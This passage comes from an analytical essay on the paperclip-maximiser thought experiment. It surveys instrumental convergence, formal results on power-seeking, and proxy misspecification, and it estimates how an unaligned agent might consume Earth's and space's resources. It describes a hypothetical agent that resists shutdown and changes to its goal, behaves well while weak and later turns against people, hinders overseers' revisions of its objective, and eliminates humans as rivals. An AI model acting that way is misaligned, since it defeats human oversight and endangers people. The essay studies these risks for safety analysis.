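The program would still be very hard to write. It would run on a physical computer inside the world it was changing, so it would have to account for the fact that damage to the computer could end its work. It would also have to keep its goal when it changed its own code, and pass the goal on to any helpers it built. Yudkowsky therefore describes a simpler, "unreflective" version in which the computer stands outside the world and no similar agents exist. He thinks the main remaining difficulty would be ontology identification, which means identifying what counts as diamond in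 whatever model of the world the agent develops.

The wiki entry *ontology identification* describes an agent that can consider only the atomic physics of about 1900 but runs in our universe, which has nuclei and obeys quantum mechanics. The agent would adopt whichever atomic simulation best predicted its observations, and what that simulation labelled "carbon" might not correspond to carbon at all. Defining carbon by its six protons requires a definition of a proton. Protons could be defined as made of quarks, but the entry adds that there may be unknown particles beneath the quarks, or current particle physics may be wrong.

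In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that making diamond was much easier than the problem people really care about. Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of giving an AI a goal comes only partly from the complexity of human values. But his argument is about giving an AI one chosen goal, and an agent that failed to make diamond because it had mistaken something else for carbon could still be extremely good at making that other thing.

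### Goals that turn out to be undefined

As an AI learns more about the world, it might also find that its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal based on what people now understand might fail in the same way.

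This agent might not stop. If it were certain that no future contained a soul, all its plans would score zero and it would have no reason to prefer any of them. But if it gave even a one-in-a-billion chance to the existence of souls, it would choose its plans based on that chance, since they tie in every other case, and would go on filling churches. By contrast, Yudkowsky's example of a truly impossible goal is making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once, which nobody could do even if paid to. Paperclips exist, and new physics would revise only the account of what they are made of.

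Tegmark also worries that a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and that time may have no end. Counting paperclip-seconds avoids this problem because the total covers the whole of history. But if the universe lasts for ever and the agent can keep some clips in existence throughout, two plans might both produce infinitely many paperclip-seconds, and the agent would need another rule to choose between them.

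Tegmark also compares the AI with people who use contraceptives. They know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, and they defeat that purpose anyway. An AI that understood itself might do the same to the goal its programmers gave it. But as he explains it, people feel loyal only to their own preferences and not to the purpose behind them, so contraception serves goals they really have. The comparison suggests that training might give an AI a different goal from the intended one, but it does not show an agent giving up its own goal.

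Tegmark accepts that goals stated purely in physical quantities would stay well defined, such as maximising the universe's computing capacity or the share of its matter in the form of E. coli. Humans are not the best way to achieve any such goal, so he expects a superintelligence with one could do better by eliminating them.

*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) examines Tegmark's argument as one of four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals. That theory consists of the orthogonality thesis and the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would share many instrumental ones. Häggström judges the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thinks they call for caution about predictions based on the theory. For the paperclip maximiser, this caution applies mainly to predictions about what it would make.

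### Whether interpreting a goal leads to ethics

Petersen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the vagueness of goals. Programmers cannot settle every borderline case in advance. Even if they scan a sample clip and tell the agent to make things like it, they have not specified whether the likeness includes the clip's history or the dust on its surface. The agent therefore has to work out the details itself, using some standard. This is puzzling because any standard by which an agent could correct its final goal seems to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is for the agent to adjust its beliefs and goals until they cohere, as when it drops the aim of making clips from a material that it learns does not exist.

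Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Since she knows she will be horrified when the day comes, she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent agent avoids such conflicts by cooperating with its future selves.

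Because software can be copied and rewritten, Petersen sees no sharp line between an agent's future self and its descendant. He extends the point backwards to the agent's designers. If their aims are continuous with its own, the agent will consider why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Even if the designer is a mad scientist, her goals are continuous with other people's in the same way. The agent therefore ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

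The argument is weak where it extends cooperation from the agent's successors back to its designers. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to cooperate with its successors, because they will make more paperclips. It has no such reason to follow its designers' wishes once they can no longer affect the number of clips. Coherence alone does not give it a reason either, and Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's point that a Caligula bent on maximising suffering could be thoroughly coherent. The agent could also settle borderline cases by a fixed measure of similarity to a set of sample clips, without considering what anyone wanted the clips for.

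In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers the objection that a paperclip maximiser would recognise a better goal and switch to it. He argues that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer also doesn't quite apply to Petersen's agent, which is still working out what its goal is. The standard that agent uses to fill in the details determines what it becomes, and Petersen has to assume that this standard leads back to human purposes.

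Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also allows that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size. If such a simple goal were enough for a superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". The diamond problem suggests that it would be hard to write an exact specification that would still work if our understanding of physics changed. But a botched specification can still give the agent a definite goal, under which some object, perhaps one nobody has thought of, scores best.

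## How the agent would turn resources into paperclips

Once the agent has a definite rule for what counts as a paperclip, it still needs matter, energy and machinery. Its best plan is probably to build factories long before it makes paperclips in large numbers, just as a farmer who wants as many apples as possible over fifty years spends the first seasons planting trees. The plan has six stages, which can overlap, and each depends on something that nobody can yet build.

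| Stage | What the agent does | What does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Secure itself | Guards against shutdown and against changes to its goal | An AI that could withstand a determined human effort to stop it |
| Gain resources | Acquires computers, raw materials and energy | Mines and factories that run and copy themselves without people |
| Improve its methods | Looks for better clips and better machines | General-purpose manufacturing at the scale of molecules |
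| Expand | Takes planets apart and sends probes to other stars | Heavy industry in space and self-copying probes |
| Produce | Turns the matter it controls into paperclips | A way to reach the Earth's core, and to turn other elements into iron in bulk |
| Use up its machinery | Makes its factories, and most of itself, into paperclips | Machines that can take each other apart almost completely |

The agent has to protect itself early because the later stages depend on its survival. It would take almost any precaution that made people less likely to switch it off. While it is weak, the best precaution may be to behave well. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only to serve its goal would act against people as soon as that served the goal better.

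Bostrom also thinks that software, which can copy itself and move between machines, would have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular copy of itself. The agent would hand over to a successor that would make more paperclips, even if the handover destroyed the original agent.

### Growing before producing

A simple model shows how long the agent should put off production. Suppose it starts with one factory, which can make either paperclips or more factories. As long as all the factories make factories, their number grows at a constant rate r, so there are e^(rt) of them after t years. The agent wants as many paperclips as possible by a deadline T. If it builds factories until time s and makes only clips from then on, its total is

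e^(rs) × (T − s),

where one unit is what a single factory makes in a year. Waiting longer increases the number of factories but leaves them less time to work. The two effects balance when the remaining time, T − s, equals 1/r, so the best moment to switch is T − 1/r.

If the factories double in number every year, r is about 0.69 and 1/r is about 1.44 years. With a deadline of 50 years, the agent should make no paperclips until about year 48.6. It ends up with about 6 × 10¹⁴ units, compared with 50 if the original factory had made paperclips from the start. An agent that switched to making paperclips at year 40 would get less than 2% of the best total.

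The agent gains nothing by dividing its factories between growth and making clips. A factory that spends a day on growth adds r days' worth of new factory capacity, which can make clips for the rest of the period. While more than 1/r years remain, that capacity will make more clips than the factory could have made that day. The comparison is the same for every factory, so they should all switch to making clips at the same time.

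If the agent counts paperclip-seconds, clips made earlier score more, so it should switch sooner. If every clip lasts until the deadline, factories that start work at time s score e^(rs)(T − s)²/2, which is greatest when T − s equals 2/r. In the example, the switch moves to about year 47.1.

In the 1950s, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a similar pattern when they considered an economy that has to reach a certain mix of goods by a distant date. According to their turnpike theorem, the best plan brings the economy close to the mix that grows fastest, keeps it there for most of the period, and turns towards the target only near the end. The factory model is much simpler, with one kind of equipment, but it behaves the same way. Its final stretch of clip-making lasts 1.44 years whether the deadline is 50 years away or 500.

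However, growth at a constant rate cannot last that long. A one-tonne factory that doubled every year would reach the mass of the Earth after about 72 years. The model therefore describes the early part of the plan, while plenty of matter is still within reach.

### Searching for better methods

The factories in the model never improve, but a real agent would also look for better ones. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes how a paperclip maximiser might divide its resources. It would use some to look for better ways to make paperclips or to harvest matter and energy from stars, and the rest for harvesting and production. It might harvest for a long time before making any paperclips. It would repeatedly use the best method it had found so far. As further thought brought smaller improvements, it would spend less time thinking and more making paperclips.

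The maximiser would explore new methods only when it expected to gain paperclips by doing so, and it might not need to experiment at all if it could calculate the answer. Yudkowsky accepts that exploring is useful, since an agent that never explores can get stuck with a poor method, but he denies that it requires boredom. People evolved to enjoy novelty because this helped their ancestors to explore, and now they want it for its own sake.

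The value of more research depends on how much production time remains. Suppose the agent has 1,000 years left and could stop production for a year to do research. It would make more paperclips overall if the research raised output by more than about 0.1% from then on. With only ten years left, the research would have to raise output by more than 11%. So the agent would cut back its research as the end approached, even if discoveries came as easily as before.

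With a long enough future, though, the agent might keep thinking for a very long time. Suppose it had a trillion years left, and each year of research had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing new physics that would double its output. On average, a year of research would then be worth about a million years of production. Yudkowsky's prediction that thinking would dwindle therefore depends on how quickly the chance of a major discovery falls.

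Maintaining intelligence also takes resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. A paperclip maximiser with nothing left to discover would have a similar reason to get rid of most of its computers.

### Why agents with other goals would start the same way

The factory model works the same way whatever the factories finally make. An agent that wanted staples would also build factories until year 48.6, and until then an observer might be unable to tell it from the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence,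 better technology and more resources.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) had already given a similar list in *The Basic AI Drives*. It includes protecting both the goal and the system that measures success from corruption. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns for instrumental reasons, and that nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

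The reference site Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* tests whether a strategy is convergent by considering agents with very different goals: a paperclip maximiser, a diamond maximiser, an AI that only wants to keep a button pressed, and one that wants a flourishing civilisation across many galaxies. If all four would want to move matter and energy efficiently, that strategy is probably convergent. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared about only one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere, for instance to defend that region or to work out how best to use it. The same reasoning would apply to the button-presser, even though its goal seems to require very little.

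There are exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Bostrom adds that an agent without easy ways of gathering resources may find that getting more isn't worth the trouble, and that one with powerful rivals may find that the rivals have already taken everything.

The thesis matters because it lets us extend the lesson of the paperclip maximiser to agents whose goals we don't know. We hardly need it to predict what the maximiser itself would do, because we know its goal and can see that steel and electricity would help it make paperclips.

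### What the formal results prove

Several researchers have tried to formalise the thesis mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. In each region, the agent can take actions that consume or produce resources, and it can spend resources from one region in another. The agent always finds the plan with the highest utility, which is the sum of the scores for the regions' final states.

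Suppose this agent doesn't care about one region, such as a desert. If it can extract resources from the desert without lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources, then every optimal plan takes resources from the desert. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the desert, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the desert's condition could make to its score.

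These theorems prove only that the agent takes something. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example to show how much it might take. In the example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit except perhaps one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits.

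The model leaves out much of the first stage. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so nothing can damage it unless someone adds a rule that allows this. It also always finds the best plan, which no real agent could guarantee. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits, and say that the model is little help in predicting when a particular, imperfect system would begin to behave this way.

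In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of result, which the philosopher David Thorstad restates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. For example, it might be able to either shut down and stay in that state for ever, or keep running and settle in any of nine other states. The shutdown state has the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states. In the other nine tenths, a patient agent would prefer to keep running.

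The general theorem applies when the options that follow one move include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. The first move, which keeps at least as many options open, is then optimal for at least as many orderings of the rewards. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the most general of these results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's surroundings or its goals. He models an agent that makes a series of choices, some with uncertain results. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He assumes that it maximises expected utility but treats its goals as unknown, so that no outcome is more likely than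 another to be the one it wants.

Such an agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. It is almost certain to choose one that extends its abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, and it will accept some risk or loss to get there. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays alive can usually still choose to do nothing, so surviving takes away none of its options.

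Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees success, to the boost, which gives it a five-sixths chance. An agent that is happy with only one prefers the boost, which gives it a half chance instead of a third. We can't tell which option the agent would regard as more powerful without knowing its goals.

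The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal makes such power attractive. The paperclip story assumes an agent of this kind. Tarsney thinks that in a world where many agents keep each other in check, the convergence of goals might help relatively little in predicting how they would behave.

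### Objections to the convergence thesis

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine an agent with randomly chosen desires. He concluded that we should give no better than even odds that it would choose survival, greater intelligence, new technology or more resources. A reader of his draft replied that his basic model has no later choices, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about agents wanting to be in a better position later. Tarsney's results cover later choices, and they support the thesis when one position clearly offers more than another.

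Thorstad objects that the usual argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that many agents are likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower everyone else. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorem establishes it.

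Thorstad also doubts that counting rewards reveals much about real agents. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep in different ways. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many orderings as either alternative. If agents would really go there, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is also weak evidence that they would avoid shutdown.

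A paperclip maximiser would not go to Dreamland to count sheep, because that makes no paperclips. It would also have no scruples about robbing banks, because its objective counts only paperclips. Thorstad's criticisms therefore count against the claim that an agent with an unknown goal would probably act the same way, but not against the paperclip story itself.

Much of the disagreement is about how much we know about an AI's goals. In another of Thorstad's examples, someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values this person assigns to the two outcomes would produce someone who enjoys robbery, but Thorstad denies that the person could easily have turned out that way. He expects something similar to be true of a superintelligent AI with reasonable training. Tarsney acknowledges that his theorems assume ignorance without showing that the assumption is right.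 But he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Others argue that powerful AI systems would do better to trade with people than to take what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade can be the best way to get resources, but only while it yields more than force would. They also argue that the abundance of matter and energy in space would not lead an AI to leave the Earth alone, unless taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy.

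### How many paperclips the Earth could yield

Roughly 32% of the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms is iron, enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. If the agent could turn all the other elements into iron, it could make about three times as many. This would mean changing atomic nuclei, mostly those of oxygen, silicon and magnesium, on a scale far beyond what people can do.

Most of the Earth's iron is in the core, under nearly 2,900 kilometres of rock. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Earth receives about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight (Freitas, 1999, *Nanomedicine, Volume I*). Even if the agent used all of it, the job would take about 45 million years. The Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would supply the same energy in about a week. An agent that wanted the core would therefore benefit from building solar collectors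 in space first.

Heat also limits how fast the agent could work. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Freitas puts humanity's energy use in 1998 at about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts. If an industry started at that level and doubled its energy use every year, after about 14 years it would use as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. The yearly doubling in the factory model would overheat the planet long before year 48.6.

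Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, studied how fast microscopic self-copying machines could consume the living matter on Earth. He assumed that they would use about 100 million joules per kilogram processed. The blog post *just what we need* quotes his conclusion that the smallest plausible machine might copy itself in about 100 seconds. In theory, its descendants could consume all the living matter in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. This is roughly the time needed for the 110 or so doublings that would turn one such machine into 10¹⁵ kilograms of them.

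The machines would release about 10²³ joules of heat in processing 10¹⁵ kilograms at Freitas's rate. Over 10,000 seconds, that is more than 50 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Freitas thinks people would detect this heat at once and could stop the machines before they did significant damage. To keep their heat below 1% of the power of that sunlight, the machines would have to spread the work over nearly two years.

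Peter McCluskey replied that Freitas's limits are less strict than they look. The machines could run hotter on average than Freitas supposed, or move heat away from the places where they were still spreading. They could also begin by cutting living things into small pieces, which takes relatively little energy, and leave most of the chemical processing for later. A heat limit on processing therefore does not necessarily limit the damage.

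For a whole planet, heat is a much more serious obstacle. If the agent used 100 million joules for every kilogram of the Earth, it would have to get rid of about 6 × 10³² joules. With the surface at about 730°C, hot enough to glow red, the planet would take about 650,000 years to radiate that much heat. A method that used a tenth of the energy would still take about 65,000 years. The agent could go faster by spreading the material out in space, which would give it far more surface to radiate from.

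Large machines would also be slower to copy themselves than microscopic ones. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the time needed for a given design is expected to grow in proportion to the machine's length, so a machine with a thousand times the mass would take ten times as long. Doubling every year is therefore an assumption about technology that does not exist, and the actual doubling time could be much longer or shorter.

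### Other planets and other galaxies

The Sun contains over a thousand times as much iron as the Earth, and other stars contain far more. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes how a civilisation might spread to other galaxies. The civilisation would dismantle Mercury and use the material to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors around the Sun that collects most of its light. The dismantling would take about 31 years, with energy from the first mirrors helping to build the rest. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy within reach.

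Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, explains that half of Mercury's mass, mostly iron and oxygen, would make a shell about half a millimetre thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun. He considers taking a planet apart a conservative assumption, because the alternative is to assume new materials so strong and light that the builders would need much less matter. But nobody has mined another planet or built a machine that could reach a distant star and copy itself from material there. MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014) quotes the paper's condition, "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation".

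A paperclip maximiser with a Dyson swarm could launch its probes to other galaxies using about six hours of the Sun's output, roughly a thirtieth of the energy needed to take the Earth apart. It would have good reason to launch them before it mined the Earth's core, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying galaxies out of reach, while the core would still be there later.

How many galaxies the agent could reach depends on the speed of its probes. *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a LessWrong summary of that paper, gives 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars and the agent obtains only one Earth's worth of iron per star, the fastest probes would lead to about 8 × 10⁴⁷ one-gram paperclips. Launching a probe at 99% of the speed of light takes about 39 times as much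 energy as launching the same probe at 50%, but the extra energy is tiny compared with the resources gained by reaching about 36 times as many galaxies.

Bostrom points out that the agent needs to launch only one successful probe, since copies of that probe would continue the spread. He also considers an agent that cares less about results the further off they are. It would give little weight to both the distant rewards of later launches and the resources they used, so it would still find each launch worthwhile. The machinery would fill a roughly spherical region, growing at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

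The limited speed of expansion changes when production can start. In the factory model, every factory helps the others to grow until the switch to making paperclips. But once the probes are far from the Sun, the factories near it can do little to help the frontier expand, because the probes copy themselves from local material. Those factories could start making paperclips while the frontier was still expanding, so production would spread outwards behind the probes.

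These details are much less certain than the arithmetic. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a newer model by the astronomer David Kipping, whose only inputs are how often civilisations begin to spread, how fast they spread and when the first probes appear. Kipping's model leaves out how the probes would work because assumptions about advanced technology tend to become outdated, as happened with the canals that astronomers once thought they saw on Mars. A superintelligent agent might well use methods that Armstrong and Sandberg never considered, but it would still have a reason to expand if doing so took few resources.

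### Using up the machinery

When the raw material within reach runs out, the factories are the largest source of matter left. If the agent cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end, a 1,000-tonne factory with nothing left to process is worth a billion one-gram clips as scrap. Other machines could take it apart, smaller machines could take those apart, and so on. A machine has to remain to bend the last clip, but if it weighs a kilogram, the agent loses only 1,000 clips out of 10²⁷ or more.

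An agent that counts paperclip-seconds would keep more of its machinery. Suppose clips rust away in a century without care, and a tonne of repair machines can keep 1,000 tonnes of clips in good condition for 10,000 years. The agent could then give up about 0.1% of its clips to make the rest last a hundred times as long. It might also keep some defences in case another agent arrived to take the metal.

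The same accounting applies to the computers that run the agent. The agent would keep a one-kilogram computer only as long as the computer saved more paperclip-seconds than the agent would gain by turning it into a thousand clips.

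## What happens to living things and other existing structure

Forests, cities and people have no value under the agent's objective, so it has no more reason to spare them than its own computers, which it would scrap for paperclips. It will leave something intact only while doing so yields more clips than using its matter, energy or land would. The agent could kill people without hating them. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

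Like the maximiser, a developer who drains a pond to build a car park usually has nothing against the frogs. But the developer may face planning laws or angry neighbours, or may feel bad and pay someone to move the frogs. The maximiser would move them only if that led to more paperclips.

### What a person is worth in paperclips

The line about atoms overstates what the agent would gain from human bodies. An adult's body holds about 4 grams of iron, enough for four one-gram clips. All 8.2 billion people together hold about 33,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in roughly nine minutes. Buildings, vehicles and machines contain several tonnes of steel per person, about a million times the iron in a person's body. If the agent could turn other elements into iron, it could use whole bodies, but humanity is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

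The land that people live on is worth far more to the agent. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. With average sunlight of 10⁷ joules per square metre per day, solar panels that convert a fifth of the light would produce about 46 kilowatts from that area. Making steel takes roughly 20 kilojoules per gram, so the field that feeds one person could power the making of about 70 million clips a year.

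Living matter is also a fuel. At the earlier estimate of 10⁸ joules per square metre, life on the Earth's land holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules, enough to power the human economy of 1998 for about 40 years. The Sun gives out as much energy in 40 microseconds, but Soares points out that an indifferent agent can burn the forests and use the sunlight too.

Even if the agent left every forest standing, a Dyson swarm that took all the Sun's light would freeze the Earth. Heat could kill people sooner. If machines added heat equal to half the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the atmosphere otherwise stayed the same, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15°C to about 46°C. With the yearly doubling described in the last section, this would take a little over twelve years. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano also thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a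 more plausible danger than a blocked-out Sun.

People could also interfere with the agent. Soares points out that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He expects the agent to find it easier to get rid of people than to monitor them all indefinitely.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) describes the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment for the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables.

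Suppose a factory's software chooses how much water to take from a river, and its objective counts only output. If each extra litre adds a little to output, the software will take the whole river. The objective has no term for fish, so losing them doesn't reduce how much water the software takes.

Russell is right to write "often", because the software has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect output, such as the names of the fish. It might also choose a moderate value for a variable that does. A paperclip factory might run best at 200°C, for example, which is moderate for a machine.

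Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove theorems about this pattern in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. The attributes compete for shared resources, so raising one far enough means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. People give a machine a proxy objective that rises with some attributes and omits the rest, and the machine improves the proxy as far as the resources allow.

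If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy score, so the machine would not yet have reached its final state.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows what happens if no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

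| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain up to the second row, because the system is raising attributes that were scarce, but they lose after that. The system still takes the last step, which adds only about 0.14 to the proxy score and reduces total value by nearly 2. Because the proxy score rises throughout, it can't be used to tell when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which strong optimisation causes arbitrarily large losses in omitted features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimisation, since nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

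The damage in the table is moderate, because the total falls by less than a third from its peak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that pushing the attributes too far in any direction must either exceed the resources or leave people badly off. More exactly, for any level of value, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. This condition fails if a unit of one attribute always takes the same resources and adds the same value as a unit of another, because the machine can then move everything from one to the other without making people worse off. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each further unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it takes.

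The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. People's physical needs seem to meet this condition easily. Extra air cannot make up for a lack of warmth, so the total value of people's lives would drop to nothing well before the temperature reached its minimum.

Most of the model's other assumptions fit the paperclip story by construction. The proxy never changes, nobody stops the machine, and it eventually gets as close to the best proxy score as it can. But the assumption that the things people value compete with paperclips for resources needs support. This is clearly true of farmland and sunlight. It is less clear for something like a mathematical proof, which takes almost no resources once written down, although the paper or disk still contains usable matter.

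Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can benefit from an incomplete proxy if the machine keeps the omitted attributes constant, or if people keep revising the proxy and the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the machine must not hinder these revisions. A paperclip maximiser would hinder them if it could, because a revised objective would lead to fewer clips.

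### How much information a safe objective needs

One response is to write a much longer objective that includes everything people care about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information such an objective would have to contain. In their model, a true reward scores each outcome between −1 and 1 by how much the designer likes it. The agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward instead of the true one. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

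Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average result an agent can get when it acts without any information about its surroundings or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best average result, judged by the true reward, from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function chosen without any such information. They expect this to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for no good reason.

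A catastrophe is an expected true reward below some threshold between the two baselines. The threshold must be at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. A catastrophe therefore need not kill everyone, and even worse results are possible, for example from an agent that maximised the opposite of what people want.

The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

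bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of bringing it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. We can sort the outcomes into a billion groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick whichever outcome in that group the proxy ranks highest. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in about half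 the groups, which takes about 9 bits per group, or 9 billion bits in all.

That is only about 1.1 gigabytes, less than many films take up. Marklund and colleagues expect far more, because their outcomes are complete histories. They suggest that specifying a single one for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of them because it wouldn't be known in advance which were attainable. This conclusion requires safe outcomes to be vastly rarer than one in a million. That is plausible if outcomes are complete histories, just as nearly all random strings of letters are gibberish.

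The theorem also relies on several conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds the best plan for the proxy.
- Which results are attainable has nothing to do with which are good.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the rest.

The last condition is the least realistic. Anyone who learns that people like a world with healthy children can guess that they would like a similar world with one more tree. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that p now describes how attainable the groups are. They argue that p could still be tiny, since similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together.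 But a broad group such as "people go on living much as they do now" might be attainable in almost any environment. The factor 1/p would then be close to one, and the designer might need far less information.

We don't need either theorem for the paperclip maximiser. A clip count chosen without regard to human wishes contains no information about the true reward. By definition, an agent that maximises it cannot do better on average than the primordial value, so the result counts as a catastrophe. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the primordial value is far below the contemporary one, which Marklund and colleagues illustrate but do not prove. The main reason to accept this assumption is the competition for land, energy and a habitable temperature.

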